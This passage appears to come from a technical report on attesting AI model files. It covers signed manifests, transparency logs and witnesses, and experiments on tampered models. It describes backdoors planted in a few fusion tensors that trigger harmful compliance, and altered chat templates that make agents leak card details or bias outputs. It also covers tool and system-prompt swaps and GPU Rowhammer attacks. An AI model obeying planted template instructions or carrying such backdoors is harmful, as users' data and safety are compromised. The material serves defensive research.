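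If the company holds the files, it can compute the digests with its own software. Otherwise the measurement has to come from a part of the machine that the supplier can't control, which trusted execution environments are designed to provide.

### The authority's answers

The authority can give four answers:

| Answer | Meaning | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Match | All identifiers agree with a current record. | Use the model if its recorded claims are acceptable. |
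| Mismatch | The named version has a record, but at least one identifier differs. | Don't load the model until the cause is clear. |
| Unknown | The authority has no record of this model. | Treat the model as unchecked. |
| Withdrawn | The identifiers agree, but the issuer has retracted this version. | Change to a newer version. |

The authority can return "mismatch" only if the request names a model and version. If the request contains only a digest, the authority can't distinguish a tampered copy of a well-known model from a model it has no record of, so it returns "unknown" for both.

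The authority should keep the records of withdrawn models. If it deleted them, it would answer "unknown" when asked about a model with a known flaw, and users would miss the warning. Under the 2026 standard, an issuer who learns that the quality of a registered item has changed should register a new statement under the same name. The old statement stays, and the authority bases its answer on the latest one.

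If software loads a model even when the authority doesn't answer, an attacker can defeat the check by blocking the connection. Birkholz and colleagues set the opposite default, in which the relying party distrusts the other side until it has a valid result. With that default, a failure at the authority can stop honest users from loading their models.

### An example

The following record and the model it describes are invented. The record's digests are shortened here, but a real record must contain all 64 characters of each.

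```
record:      48213
model:       harbour-7b
version:     1.2
issuer:      Example Lab
registered:  2026-09-14
status:      current
root digest: 9c41e7d0...
files:
  model.safetensors     4e8a02b7...
  config.json           71b0cc95...
  tokenizer.json        d3f61a28...
  chat_template.jinja   a05e94f1...
signed by:   Example Lab, the authority
```

An intruder at a company that uses the model adds one line to the chat template, which tells the model to recommend a certain supplier. At the next check, the company's software recomputes the digests:

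| Item | Record | Company's copy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `model.safetensors` | 4e8a02b7 | 4e8a02b7 | Same |
| `config.json` | 71b0cc95 | 71b0cc95 | Same |
| `tokenizer.json` | d3f61a28 | d3f61a28 | Same |
| `chat_template.jinja` | a05e94f1 | 6d13b8ce | Different |
| Root digest | 9c41e7d0 | 2b7fd836 | Different |

The authority answers "mismatch" and names the chat template. The company can replace that small file without downloading the weights again.

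The developer might also have repaired the template, as the maintainers of Gemma and gpt-oss-120b have done. Example Lab would then have registered the repaired model as version 1.3 with its own root digest, so the authority can search its other records for 2b7fd836. If it finds nothing, the change did not come from a registered release. It may still be a harmless edit by one of the company's own engineers, and the company now knows to ask them.

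### OpenSSF Model Signing

The main published format for signed manifests of models is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. Google (2025) announced the first stable version of the software library in April. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented the file format in June. Despite the "stable" label, the package page for the October release, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), still classes the software as alpha.

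An OMS signature is a separate file, usually called `model.sig`, with three layers.

The innermost layer is the manifest, which OMS writes as an *in-toto statement*. In-toto is a project for recording how people produce software. Its *Statement layer specification* defines four fields: the type of document, the files the statement is about (the *subject*), the type of claim, and the claim itself (the *predicate*). In OMS, the subject lists each file's path and digest. The predicate can hold more information, and the library's developers intend to put model cards there.

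The middle layer is a Dead Simple Signing Envelope (DSSE), which keeps the statement and its signature together.

The outermost layer is a *Sigstore bundle*. Sigstore is an open-source project for signing software, and its bundle adds whatever a checker needs to verify the signature, such as a public key or a certificate. (A *certificate* is a signed statement that a certain public key belongs to a certain person or organisation.)

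The checking software first verifies the signature, then extracts the manifest and compares it with the files on disk. Red Hat demonstrated this on IBM's granite-3.2-2b-instruct, and the unmodified model passed. After the testers deleted `config.json`, the check failed with the error "Signature mismatch", although the signature was still valid and only the files had changed.

Because the signature is a separate file, the same method works for every model format. The Coalition for Secure AI considered storing signatures inside the model files but rejected the idea because developers would have had to adapt a growing number of formats.

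Some details can weaken a check:

- **Excluded files.** IBM tells users who check its Granite models to exclude the `.git` folder, which holds version history, and a related settings file. These have no role in running the model, but anything a user excludes goes unchecked.
- **No tensor digests.** The October 2025 release can hash whole files or portions of files but not individual tensors. Dividing the same weights into different shards therefore invalidates the signature.
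- **Weak hash functions.** Under the general in-toto rules, two sets of digests match if any one of them matches. If a statement lists both a SHA-1 and a SHA-256 digest and the checker accepts both functions, a match on SHA-1 alone is enough. Checkers should therefore accept only strong functions.

### The choice of keys

OMS lets the signer choose the key. A developer can use a bare key pair, but must then find a safe way to give users the public key. A certificate solves this problem if an organisation that users already trust has issued it, but a self-signed certificate does not, because nobody else vouches for it. The library can also use keys stored in special hardware that signs without revealing them.

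The default is Sigstore's "keyless" method. It does use a key, but the developer doesn't have to keep one. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes the process:

1. The developer logs in with an existing account, for example at Google, GitHub or Microsoft. An automated training system can use an identity of its own.
2. Sigstore issues a certificate that connects this identity with a new key. It is valid just long enough to sign one model.
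3. The developer's software signs the manifest.
4. The signature and certificate go into Sigstore's public log, which returns a proof that it has stored them.

A thief who steals a long-term key can sign tampered models for years, but a stolen key is of little use if its certificate expires within minutes. Users can still verify the developer's signature after that, because the log shows that the developer signed while the certificate was valid.

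The checker has to specify whose signature to expect, because an attacker can use their own ordinary account to put a valid signature on a tampered copy of Granite. IBM therefore tells users to check for a particular IBM address.

If Valsorda is right about the weaknesses of December 2026, some of these signatures need replacing. The library's instructions for making a key pair use P-256, an elliptic curve that Valsorda thinks is probably broken. For keys in special hardware, the library accepts P-256 and two larger curves, P-384 and P-521, but no post-quantum algorithms.

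### Claims about a model

An attestation record can hold more than digests. The Coalition for Secure AI distinguishes three kinds of claim:

| Claim | Form | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Model X has this digest, according to A. | Recompute the digest. |
| Provenance | Model X came from process P with inputs I, according to A. | Examine records of the process, because the files don't reveal it. |
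| Property | Model X has property P, such as a test score, according to A. | Repeat the test. |

Anyone who has the files can test an integrity claim in a few minutes. A provenance claim is much harder to test, since nobody can tell from the weights alone exactly which data the developer used. The digest at least identifies the model that the claim is about.

The Coalition also describes three levels of maturity for organisations that sign models:

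- **Level 1, basic integrity:** The organisation signs the model as a set of files, so that users can tell who released it and whether it has changed.
- **Level 2, chained signatures:** Each signature also refers to the models and other components that the new model came from.
- **Level 3, structured claims:** Signed records describe the training process, the model's properties and its compliance with rules, and software decides automatically whether to admit the model.

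An organisation at the third level will often receive models from suppliers at the first level. The Coalition says the organisation's software should then check what it can and continue with a weaker guarantee.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate of the kind the third level requires. A developer would sign claims about the training data, code, software versions, settings and hardware, and tie them to the finished model's digest. Further claims would cover the model's release, such as its file format, malware scan results and the permissions it needs. The gate would then allow, block or quarantine the model.

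In an example from Tan and colleagues, a team downloads an unsigned model in a format that can run code as it loads. The gate quarantines the model and lists what is missing, so that the team can convert the model to a safe format or ask for a signature. If the model tries to contact an outside server during an isolated trial run, the gate blocks it. Tan and colleagues have not yet tested the gate, and they accept that it can't reliably detect subtle backdoors.

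Other parties can add claims later without changing the developer's signature. *Model Transfer and Attestation Lifecycle*, by ralphbean, proposes giving each new attestation its own Sigstore bundle, with the model's root digest as the subject. A company could attach its own malware scan this way.

### Recording every step

In the designs so far, the developer usually describes the training process after it ends. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), an Intel Labs project, instead records each step as it happens.

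The training software runs in a trusted execution environment. A program beside it hashes everything that goes into a step, such as a dataset and a base model, and everything that comes out. When the step ends, the program signs a record containing these hashes and a description of the hardware and software. The record also contains the hash of each input's own record, so the records form a chain from the raw data to the finished model. Changing an early record breaks its link to the next one.

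A public log stores the records and the expected digests. Before a step begins, the software checks that each input's digest and signature are correct, that the step which produced the input ran as expected, and that the input's earlier history is complete.

Spoczynski and colleagues tested Atlas on two fine-tuning jobs, one for BERT, an older language model, and one for a model that ranks search results. Recording added less than 8% overhead to training. Checking time grew in proportion to model size, and reusing earlier results cut it by up to half.

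Both models are small by current standards, and the prototype's secure environment is a feature of Intel's ordinary processors. Developers train large models mostly on graphics processors, for which the team reports weaker support, so the 8% may not hold for a large model. Atlas also assumes that the log's operator is honest and keeps accurate digests.

### Who can be the authority

Several kinds of organisation could run an attestation authority:

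| Authority | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | It has the original files. | It can hide its own mistakes or misconduct. |
| A model hub | It sees every upload and download. | One breach can reach both the models and the records. |
| A public log | Anyone can inspect its records. | It doesn't know whether a record is true. |
| A hardware maker | It can recognise its own chips and what they loaded. | It doesn't know which digest a model should have. |
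| A government registry | It can require developers to register. | It may have little information and be slow to update it. |

The choice depends on whom the user distrusts. If a user trusts the developer but not the hub, the developer's signature is enough. The Coalition for Secure AI regards this as one of the main benefits of signing, because a compromised hub can no longer alter a model unnoticed. A hub can still run useful checks and display the results, and users can decide whether to rely on them or repeat the checks.

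If a regulator suspects that a developer is running a different model from the one it submitted for testing, the regulator needs more than the developer's signature. It needs a record that the developer can't change later and a measurement that doesn't come from the developer.

In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) propose that national governments keep registries of the most capable models. Developers would have to register a model before releasing it and confirm or update the entry twice a year. Those who didn't comply would be fined a share of their turnover, and companies could not use unregistered models of this class.

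The proposal's summary lists what an entry should contain, including the number of parameters, the computing power used in training, the sources of the data and the results of tests. The list does not include a digest of the weights, so the registry could confirm that a developer has registered a model under a certain name, but not that a given copy is that model. Adding a root digest would take 32 bytes per version. However, developers would have to keep full entries for only the most capable models in each family, so many versions would have no digest of their own unless the rules changed.

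Users often deal with a running AI system and never see its files. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) suggests giving each *instance*, roughly one chat session, an identifier that would come with information such as test results, earlier incidents and the name of the company responsible. A bank could ask for the identifier before letting an AI system make a payment.

They describe three attacks on such a scheme. An attacker could alter an ID on its way to the bank, invent one and attribute it to a trusted company, or attach a genuine ID to a different system. Signatures help against the first two. The third is harder to stop because the ID is genuine. It resembles a dishonest supplier reporting the correct digest for a tampered model, and it needs a similar remedy, which is to tie the ID to the system that is actually responding.

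### If the authority lies or suffers a breach

If an intruder edits the authority's database but cannot use its signing key, the altered record no longer has a valid signature. An intruder who controls the signing server, however, can produce valid records for tampered models. Requiring the developer's signature on every record as well makes this harder, because the intruder must then compromise two organisations.

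A dishonest authority is harder to catch. It could sign a false answer and send it to just one customer. That customer sees a valid signature, and nobody else sees the answer.

A *transparency log* addresses this problem. It is a public list whose operator can add entries but can't remove any unnoticed. The customer's software accepts a record only with proof that the record is in the log. To deceive one customer, the authority therefore has to publish the false record where the model's developer can find it.

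Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* gives the Go Checksum Database as a working example. Google runs this log, which holds the name, version and hash of each published Go package that its download service has handled. Go's download tool checks every package against the log, and package authors don't have to manage any keys. A model hub could log root digests in the same way. Users would then notice if the hub gave them different files from everyone else, but not if somebody had altered a model before it was first logged.

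### Proofs from the log

Downloading the whole log for every check would be impractical, so the log arranges its entries in a binary hash tree. The operator periodically signs a *checkpoint*, which contains the number of entries and the root of the tree.

An *inclusion proof* shows that an entry is in the tree. Birkholz and colleagues give an example with eight entries, in which the proof for the last one consists of three digests. Counting from 1, the checker uses them as follows:

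1. It hashes entry 8 and combines the result with the digest of entry 7.
2. It combines that result with the digest that covers entries 5 and 6.
3. It combines that result with the digest that covers entries 1 to 4.
4. It compares the final result with the root in the signed checkpoint.

Every doubling of the log adds one digest to the proof. A log with a million entries needs 20 digests, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. At 32 bytes each, they take up 640 bytes. The authority can send the proof with the record, so the customer can check it without contacting the log.

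A *consistency proof* shows that the operator has only added entries since an earlier checkpoint. If the log grows from eight entries to twelve, the tree for the first eight becomes the left part of the new tree, and the proof is a single digest covering entries 9 to 12. The checker combines the old root with this digest and should get the new root. If the operator had changed or removed any of the first eight entries, the result would not match. Consistency proofs are usually longer, but for a million entries they too need only about 20 digests.

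Browsers and website operators already use similar logs to detect false website certificates. Under the IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, a log's operator can sign a promise to add a certificate later. Anyone who holds the promise can demand an inclusion proof afterwards. If the operator can't supply one, the signed promise is evidence of the operator's misbehavior.

### Monitors and witnesses

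A log makes false records visible but doesn't prevent them, so someone has to check it. For models, the natural *monitor* is the developer, who knows which digests it has released and can search the log for any others under its name. Sigstore asks developers to do this and is building a tool for it. A developer who never checks gets little protection, and even a careful one may find a false record only after a customer has used the tampered model.

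Monitoring also fails if the operator shows the monitor an old checkpoint that leaves out recent entries, so Valsorda recommends checking the checkpoint's age.

A more determined operator could create a *split view* by keeping two versions of the log. The operator shows the version with the false record only to the victim and shows everybody else a version that looks clean. Each version gives valid proofs, so neither side notices unless they compare checkpoints.

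Independent *witnesses* make a split view much harder. A witness stores the last checkpoint it signed and signs a new one only after a consistency proof shows that it extends the old one. The customer's software accepts only checkpoints with enough witness signatures.

If there are five witnesses and the software requires three signatures, any two groups of three share at least one witness. For both versions of the log to get enough signatures, that witness would have to sign two conflicting checkpoints, which an honest witness never does. In general, if the software requires *k* signatures from *n* witnesses, at least 2*k* − *n* of them must be dishonest or compromised for both versions to get enough signatures. Requiring four out of five raises that number from one to three, but the log becomes unusable if two witnesses go offline.

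Sigstore has been slow to add this protection to its public log. *Rekor v2 GA* said that version 2 of Rekor, the log software, would have witnessing built in "soon". Sigstore later decided to keep version 1 as the default for the foreseeable future. Version 2 and the move to post-quantum algorithms both require changes to signing software, so the project may prefer to disrupt its users only once.

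### Lost and stolen keys

An authority that loses its signing key, for example in a disk failure, can't sign new records, but its old records remain valid. The authority has to give relying parties a new public key, and they need some way to know that the announcement is genuine. One solution is to register a spare key in advance and store it somewhere else.

Theft is worse, and the damage depends on whose key is stolen. A thief with a developer's key can sign a tampered model, but if users require an inclusion proof, the signature has to appear in the log, where the developer can find it. The same is true if the thief has the key of the service that issues certificates.

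A thief who has the log's key can sign false checkpoints and make up proofs for records that aren't in the public log. Monitors would not see the fraud, and only witnesses could prevent it. If a weakness in elliptic curves exposed the log's key, it would also expose the keys of any witnesses that use the same kind of curve. The log and enough of its witnesses would therefore need to switch to post-quantum signatures.

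## Experiments on altered model files

In theory, a digest check accepts every unchanged file and rejects every changed one. Researchers have begun to test such checks on working models. Their results match the theory, but also show that a check can easily cover the wrong files or compare the wrong thing.

### A backdoor in six tensors

In September 2026, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues planted a backdoor in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and tested whether a signed manifest would reveal the change (*BADENGRAM*, 2026). The model, released in August with open weights, has 176 billion parameters (learned numbers).

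The model has an unusual component called *gated memory*. Its main part is a table of 51 billion parameters, in which the model looks up entries for short runs of tokens. A much smaller set of *fusion tensors* transforms these entries and controls how strongly they affect the rest of the model, known as the *backbone*.

Fogel and colleagues retrained only the six fusion tensors. These hold 32.8 million parameters, or 0.019% of the model. Afterwards, a chosen phrase in the prompt, called the *trigger*, often made the model comply with harmful requests. The team measured this on two public collections of such requests, with a separately trained copy for each:

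| Copy of the model | HarmBench (115 requests) | AdvBench (50 requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no trigger | 1.7% | 0% |
| Original, with trigger | 3.5% | 0% |
| Altered, no trigger | 0.9% | 0% |
| Altered, with trigger | 47.8% | 64.0% |

The change would have been hard to notice in ordinary use. The copy trained for AdvBench answered 84 of 100 factual questions correctly, compared with 87 for the original.

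The team also wrote a program that checks the model against a signed manifest before loading it. The manifest covers every weight shard and any separate memory file. The program accepted the original *checkpoint* (a saved copy of a model's weights). After the team installed the six altered tensors, the program rejected the checkpoint and flagged only those six. A separate comparison of every tensor in the original and altered copies found the same six differences and no change in the metadata.

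Checking the memory table alone would have missed the backdoor because the table was identical in both copies, so its digest would have matched. The attack changed only how the model uses the table's entries. Checking the backbone alone would also have missed it. Checking both would have covered 99.98% of the parameters, but not the six responsible for the backdoor.

Such partial checks are a realistic mistake because gated memory lets operators keep the large table on cheaper storage than the rest of the model. Fogel and colleagues expect some companies to guard the backbone closely while letting many programs update the memory. They therefore want the manifest to cover every part and to tie each separate memory file to the version of the backbone it belongs with.

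The team confirmed the role of the fusion tensors on a model of 14.2 million parameters, which was small enough for them to study its parts separately. Altering only the fusion tensors produced the attacker's answer on 90.3% of inputs with the trigger. Also changing 72 rows of the table raised this to 96.6%. The altered copies gave exactly the same outputs after the team saved and reloaded them, so the backdoor was in the stored weights, where a digest check can detect it.

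Fogel and colleagues list what their check cannot catch:

- a model that was already malicious when its publisher signed it
- a compromise of the signing system or of the system that builds the release
- a change to the running model after the check.

The second item matters in the paper's scenario, where the attacker can rewrite the shards and sign them again. If the attacker controls the publisher's build system, the signed manifest will contain the altered shards' digests and the check will pass.

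The test compared one accepted copy with one rejected copy. This shows that the program works on a very large model, but not how often it raises false alarms, for example on copies re-saved in different shards. The team also did not try to get around the check.

### Swapped models, tools and prompts

Nguyen and Husain (2026) tested a different kind of check in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, published in November. They simulated eight organisations with five *agents* each. Agents are AI systems that act through software *tools*, such as a web search or a database. The attacks involved only two of the organisations.

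Just before an agent's model ran, a monitor compared the model, the web search tool and the *system prompt* (which holds the operator's standing instructions) with their approved versions. In three of the attacks, one of these had changed while the agent's key and certificate stayed valid, so an identity check did not detect the change.

The researchers planned 75 trials for each combination of attack and setting, with each of five wordings to be tested three times on each of five agent models. Five other language model runs served as judges and voted on whether the attack had failed.

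| What changed | What the monitor compared | Attacks stopped without this check | Attacks stopped with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | The running model and the approved one | 0% | 100% |
| The tool | The names of its module and function | 81% | 100% |
| The system prompt | Its SHA-256 digest | 27% | 100% |

Without the check, the only protection against these three attacks was the agent models' own behaviour. The altered tool returned false content and an instruction to leak data, which the models usually refused to follow. They were much less likely to resist an altered system prompt. When the attack replaced the model with GPT-3.5-Turbo, the substitute did the work because there was nothing suspicious to refuse.

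The monitor did not interfere with normal work. Agents completed 91% of ordinary tasks with no defences and 92% with all of ATI's defences switched on, in 90 trials per condition.

The percentages without the check are rough. Results for some attacks that no defence addressed still varied by 10 to 25 points between settings, which Nguyen and Husain treat as the noise level. The tool's 19-point improvement falls within that range, although the final 100% has a clear cause in the code. Four of the five judge models were also among the agent models, so they sometimes scored their own outputs.

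### How much a 100% result shows

The 75 trials were not random samples of possible attacks, so 75 successes don't show that the true failure rate is below about 4%, as they would with 95% confidence under random sampling. Before the agent's model runs, the monitor checks whether two values are equal. If they differ, the wording of the request and the choice of model don't affect the result. The first few trials showed that the code worked, and the rest could add little.

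A check can detect changes only in what it compares. If an intruder edits the code inside the web search function but keeps the function's name, a monitor that compares only names lets the altered tool through every time. A digest of the code would reveal this edit, but not a change in another program that the tool calls.

The check on the model has a similar gap. The agent models included GPT-4o-mini, whose weights OpenAI has not released, so the monitor cannot have computed their digest and has to rely on a name or similar label. If the provider served different weights under the same name, the check would still pass. Only the system prompt check covers the content itself.

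The monitor runs in the same process as the agent, and Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that whoever controls the host could falsify its report. In the simulation, it checks only the first agent that a request reaches. Nguyen and Husain have also released a software package in which one organisation sends a signed report of its model, tools and prompt, and another compares it with the approved values. The package is closer to an attestation authority, but their results come from the simulation, not the package.

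The 0% and 27% figures are more informative than the 100%, because nobody could have worked them out in advance. They show that an operator can't rely on a model to detect that somebody has replaced it or rewritten its instructions. Likewise, the digests in the BadEngram experiment were bound to differ, but it was not obvious that changing 0.019% of a large model could do so much harm.

### Altered chat templates

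An altered chat template can do comparable harm without any change to the weights. In the experiment that cut factual accuracy from 90% to 15%, Fogel and colleagues wrote the altered template to produce the same output as the original unless the trigger appeared. Ordinary test questions would not reveal the change, because the model would receive the same input as before. But the altered template's digest differs from the original's whether or not anyone uses the trigger.

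The size of the effect varied between models. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 97.2% to 0.2%, while Qwen3-4B fell only from 90.0% to 67.6%. The researchers found that models that follow instructions more faithfully tend to be easier to exploit this way, but they haven't shown that one causes the other.

The researchers also gave an altered template to a shopping agent. In all four trials that reached the checkout, the agent sent the buyer's invented card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase as usual. In three trials that never reached the checkout, it sent nothing.

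The researchers uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face and later removed them. They published the scan result for one model, which showed no warning. The scanners on Hugging Face look for malware and unsafe file formats, not extra instructions in a template. Fogel and colleagues reported the problem in June 2025. Hugging Face replied that it was not a vulnerability in its system, and LM Studio, which makes a program for running models locally, replied that users are responsible for reviewing the models they download.

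The team's own tool extracts the templates from two GGUF files and compares their SHA-256 digests. If they differ, it shows which lines have changed. But companies often edit templates for good reasons, such as to add their own safety rules. Fogel and colleagues think comparing templates with the developer's original would therefore raise too many false alarms to be practical on a large scale.

An authority could reduce the false alarms by registering more than one approved template per model. The researchers counted only 3,130 different templates in more than 1.8 million GGUF files, and the digests of all of them would take up 100 kB. Somebody would still have to read the templates and decide which are safe for which models, and a company with its own version would have to register it.

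In *BadTemplate*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) independently ran a similar experiment in which models sorted texts into categories. When Llama-3.1-70B classified film reviews as positive or negative, the trigger produced the attacker's chosen label 99.6% of the time, compared with 50% with the original template. Accuracy on normal reviews stayed at about 94%. The attack was less reliable on harder tasks. When the same model sorted product reviews into six categories, it gave the chosen label only 35.6% of the time.

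The paper also reports success rates of 91% or more on three closed models. Users can't edit the templates of those models, so the researchers put the same instruction in the system prompt. These results show that the models follow such instructions, but they don't test an altered file.

Hugging Face's scanners also missed these templates. Wang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o five times to look for harmful instructions in each of 40 altered templates. It flagged them in 15 of the 200 attempts (7.5%) and never flagged 35 of the templates. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer model may well do better. A checker with the digests of the originals could have detected all 40 alterations by comparing digests, without judging the templates' contents.

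### Altered tokenizers and configuration files

In *Nameless Tokenization*, Yang, Jang and Lim (2026) changed tokenizers to make models safer. A tokenizer converts the chat template's special markers into reserved numbers. If a user types one of these markers, the tokenizer may produce the same reserved number, and the model can't distinguish the forgery from a real marker. They found this weakness in all 256 tokenizers they examined. The setting usually recommended as a defense left 56.6% of the tokenizers vulnerable.

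The solution removes the written form of the reserved numbers, so no typed text can produce them. Accuracy rose from 8.5% to 59.9% on a test whose text contained these written forms. On text without an attack, the new tokenizer produced the same tokens as the old one.

The experiment was about defence, but it also shows that a lot depends on the tokenizer and that ordinary text reveals little about it. Comparing digests would distinguish the two versions immediately.

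Tokenizer edits like Divyanshu's also work on GGUF files. A GGUF file holds both the vocabulary and the weights, so an authority needs a separate digest for the vocabulary to tell the user that the weights are intact.

NVIDIA warns that an attacker could also alter the tokenizer after the download, while a company is packaging the model with its other software. If nobody checks the tokenizer again, the first sign of trouble may be worse performance. According to Trend Micro, a tokenizer that produces extra tokens raises processor use, slows down requests and can make a service start more servers automatically.

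The figures for configuration files come from a search for suspicious entries, not a tampering test. *A Rusty Link in the AI Supply Chain* describes a scan of 150,000 Hugging Face repositories. Simple rules flagged 35,761 of them for entries about where to fetch a model, 13,091 for entries about files and 1,324 for entries about websites. The researchers then examined 1,000 of the flagged repositories with a language model and by hand. They confirmed a risk in two, both of which referred to unknown repositories.

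Rules that raise 998 false alarms in 1,000 cases are not much use on their own. A digest comparison avoids these false alarms because it checks only whether an entry has changed, not its content. However, it might have passed both risky repositories, because their owners may have written the entries themselves.

### Accidental errors in storage and transfer

The best-known measurements of accidental errors are old and come from general research on networks and disks. None deals with AI models specifically.

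*When the CRC and TCP Checksum Disagree* (Stone and Partridge, 2000) studied errors in internet traffic, which travels in small packets that each carry a 16-bit checksum. It estimated that between one packet in 16 million and one in 10 billion had damage that the checksum missed. Downloading Gemma's 62.6 GB takes about 43 million packets of typical size. That would mean an average of two or three undetected errors per download at the higher rate, and one in about 230 downloads at the lower rate.

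Today's rate should be far lower. Model hubs use encrypted connections, which protect the data with a much stronger check than the 16-bit checksum, so a damaged packet normally breaks the connection instead of reaching the disk. Interrupted downloads and faults in the computer at either end remain a problem.

Bairavasundaram, Goodson and colleagues followed 1.53 million disk drives for 41 months (*An Analysis of Data Corruption in the Storage Stack*, 2008). They found more than 400,000 cases in which stored data no longer matched its checksum. Cheaper drives had this problem about ten times as often as expensive ones. A drive with one error was likely to have more, often close by. If a digest check finds a damaged tensor, it makes sense to check the rest of the drive before downloading the file again.

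### The time it takes to hash a model

A computer has to read every byte of a model to compute its digests. ATI's timings don't include this step because there were no weights to hash, and Nguyen and Husain also left out the digest of the system prompt. ATI's comparison of the model and the tool took 0.2 microseconds, and all the checks for one request took about 174 microseconds, most of it spent on signatures.

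A rough estimate is easy to make. One core of a recent processor with built-in SHA-256 instructions can hash about 2 GB per second. Several cores together can hash faster than most disks can supply the data, and then the disk sets the limit. The table assumes a fast solid-state drive that reads 5 GB per second and a hard disk that reads 0.2 GB per second:

| | Gemma, 62.6 GB | A model the size of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next at 16 bits per parameter, 352 GB |
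|---|---|---|
| One core, fast drive | 31 seconds | 3 minutes |
| Several cores, fast drive | 13 seconds | 70 seconds |
| Hard disk | 5 minutes | 29 minutes |

These times matter little for a server that loads a model once a month, but more for a service that starts new copies all day as demand rises.

Software can avoid much of the time spent computing digests by doing it while loading the model, since it has to read the files anyway. This is also safer, because an intruder could replace a file between a separate check and the load. Reusing an earlier result, as Atlas does, saves even more time but misses any later change to the files.

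## Experiments on models loaded and running

Someone can replace a file after a digest check but before the model loads, or alter the weights once they are in memory. Security engineers call this the gap between *time of check* and *time of use*.

The gap between computing the digests and loading the model is easy to exploit on a rented machine. Cloud companies run their customers' systems as virtual machines. A program called the *hypervisor* manages these machines and controls their disks. A malicious hypervisor could supply the genuine shards while the customer computes the digests, then supply altered ones when the model loads. The digests would match, but the customer would be running a different model.

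The customer could avoid this by reading the files into memory once, hashing them there and loading the model from that copy, but that would need enough spare memory to hold the whole model. Alternatively, the customer could check each small block as it arrives from the disk.

### Checking every disk read

Tinfoil's Modelwrap checks the blocks as they arrive. Tinfoil runs its models in *trusted execution environments*, areas that the processor isolates from all other software on the machine, including the hypervisor. When such an area starts up, the processor hashes the software in it and signs a report of the result. The weights load only afterwards, so an ordinary report does not cover them. Modelwrap therefore adds the model's root digest to the start-up state, along with a program that rejects any data that does not fit it. The process has six steps:

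1. Modelwrap downloads a fixed version of the model from Hugging Face and checks the files against the hub's own checksums.
2. It writes the files to a read-only disk image, always in the same layout, so that other people can rebuild an identical image.
3. It builds a hash tree over the image and outputs the root digest.
4. Tinfoil passes the root digest to the operating system as a start-up setting. The processor measures this setting too, so the signed report now depends on the root digest.
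5. The user's software checks the report's signature and compares the measurement with the expected one.
6. While the model loads, dm-verity, a component of Linux, intercepts every disk read. It hashes the block and follows the tree up to the root. If anything differs, the loading software gets an error instead of the data.

The operating system does the checking, so the loading software needs no changes. Android phones have used dm-verity to protect their system files since 2013.

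For a public model, anyone can repeat the first three steps and compare the root digest with the one in the report. If the model is secret, its users can confirm only that they are getting the same model every time.

Tinfoil measured how long it takes to build the image and its hash tree:

| Model | Size | Build time |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 549 MB | 5 seconds |
| gpt-oss-120b | 183 GB | 4 minutes 5 seconds |
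| Kimi K2 | 554 GB | 13 minutes 25 seconds |

The two larger builds ran at about 0.7 GB per second, and each version of a model needs only one build.

The check adds the most time during loading. When none of the files were already in memory, reading them from a fast drive took about 80% longer with the check. If the same held for the 62.6 GB Gemma model on a drive that reads 5 GB per second, loading would take about 23 seconds instead of 13. Tinfoil expects a newer version of Linux to speed up these reads by roughly 35%. All these figures come from Tinfoil, which sells the service.

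Modelwrap stops checking the weights once they are in the memory of the *graphics processor* (GPU), the chip that runs the model, so it doesn't slow the running model or detect later changes to the weights.

### Bit flips in GPU memory

Rowhammer flips bits by repeatedly reading neighbouring rows of memory. Researchers have studied it on ordinary processors since 2014. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to flip bits in the memory of a separate GPU.

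In the assumed setup, the attacker and the victim take turns on a shared GPU, as some cloud services allow. The attacker's program runs with ordinary user rights. It looks for weak spots in its own memory, arranges for the victim's weights to land on one of them, and then hammers the neighbouring memory rows.

On an NVIDIA A6000, the team found eight weak bits in the four memory banks they tested. Flipping the highest exponent bit of one weight reduced each of five image-recognition models to below 1% accuracy. The best had reached 80% before the flip.

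These models are small and old, and none is a language model. The attack also depends on the hardware. Lin and colleagues found no bit flips on an RTX 3080 or on an A100, which uses a different type of memory.

A GPU can also check its own memory. With *error-correcting code* (ECC) switched on, the A6000 appears to store one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data. The GPU uses this byte to correct any single flipped bit in the group and detect any two, but three or more may go unnoticed. The Hacker News (2025) reported that NVIDIA was urging customers to switch ECC on in response to GPUHammer. On the A6000, ECC takes up 6.25% of the memory and can slow a model by up to 10%.

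A year later, ECC was no longer enough to prevent these attacks. Memory chips detect rows that a program reads unusually often and refresh their neighbours, so attackers also read *decoy* rows to divert this defence. Earlier GPU attacks read the decoys as often as the rows next to the target. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) read the rows next to the target much more often than the decoys and timed their attack around the defence's schedule. With ECC off, this raised the number of bit flips on the A6000 from 16 per GB to about 114,000 per GB.

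With so many flips, some land close together. On four types of card, the team found 387 cases of two flips in the same 16-byte group and two cases of three flips. With ECC on, the A6000 had about one uncorrectable error per hour, and each one made the GPU unusable until someone reset it.

The GPU also keeps running for about 10 milliseconds after it detects a double error, and a program can use the corrupted data during that time. The team used this delay and the undetected triple errors to corrupt the tables that map the GPU's memory, which gave them full control of a machine from an ordinary user's account. They did not corrupt a model's weights, but an attacker with full control of a machine can rewrite the weights and falsify the results of any checking program that runs outside a trusted execution environment.

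NVIDIA issued a security notice on 21 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. In the notice, NVIDIA still recommends ECC and also advises customers to isolate devices' access to memory, monitor error counts and restrict untrusted programs, according to OffSeq's *New GPUThor attack defeats NVIDIA ECC protection for root access*.

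Monitoring can reveal an attack because the number of corrected errors rises sharply. However, Lin and colleagues found that the error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and triple errors do not trigger the GPU's repair mechanism. Operators can remove the easiest route of attack by not sharing the GPU with strangers.

### Checksums for weights in memory

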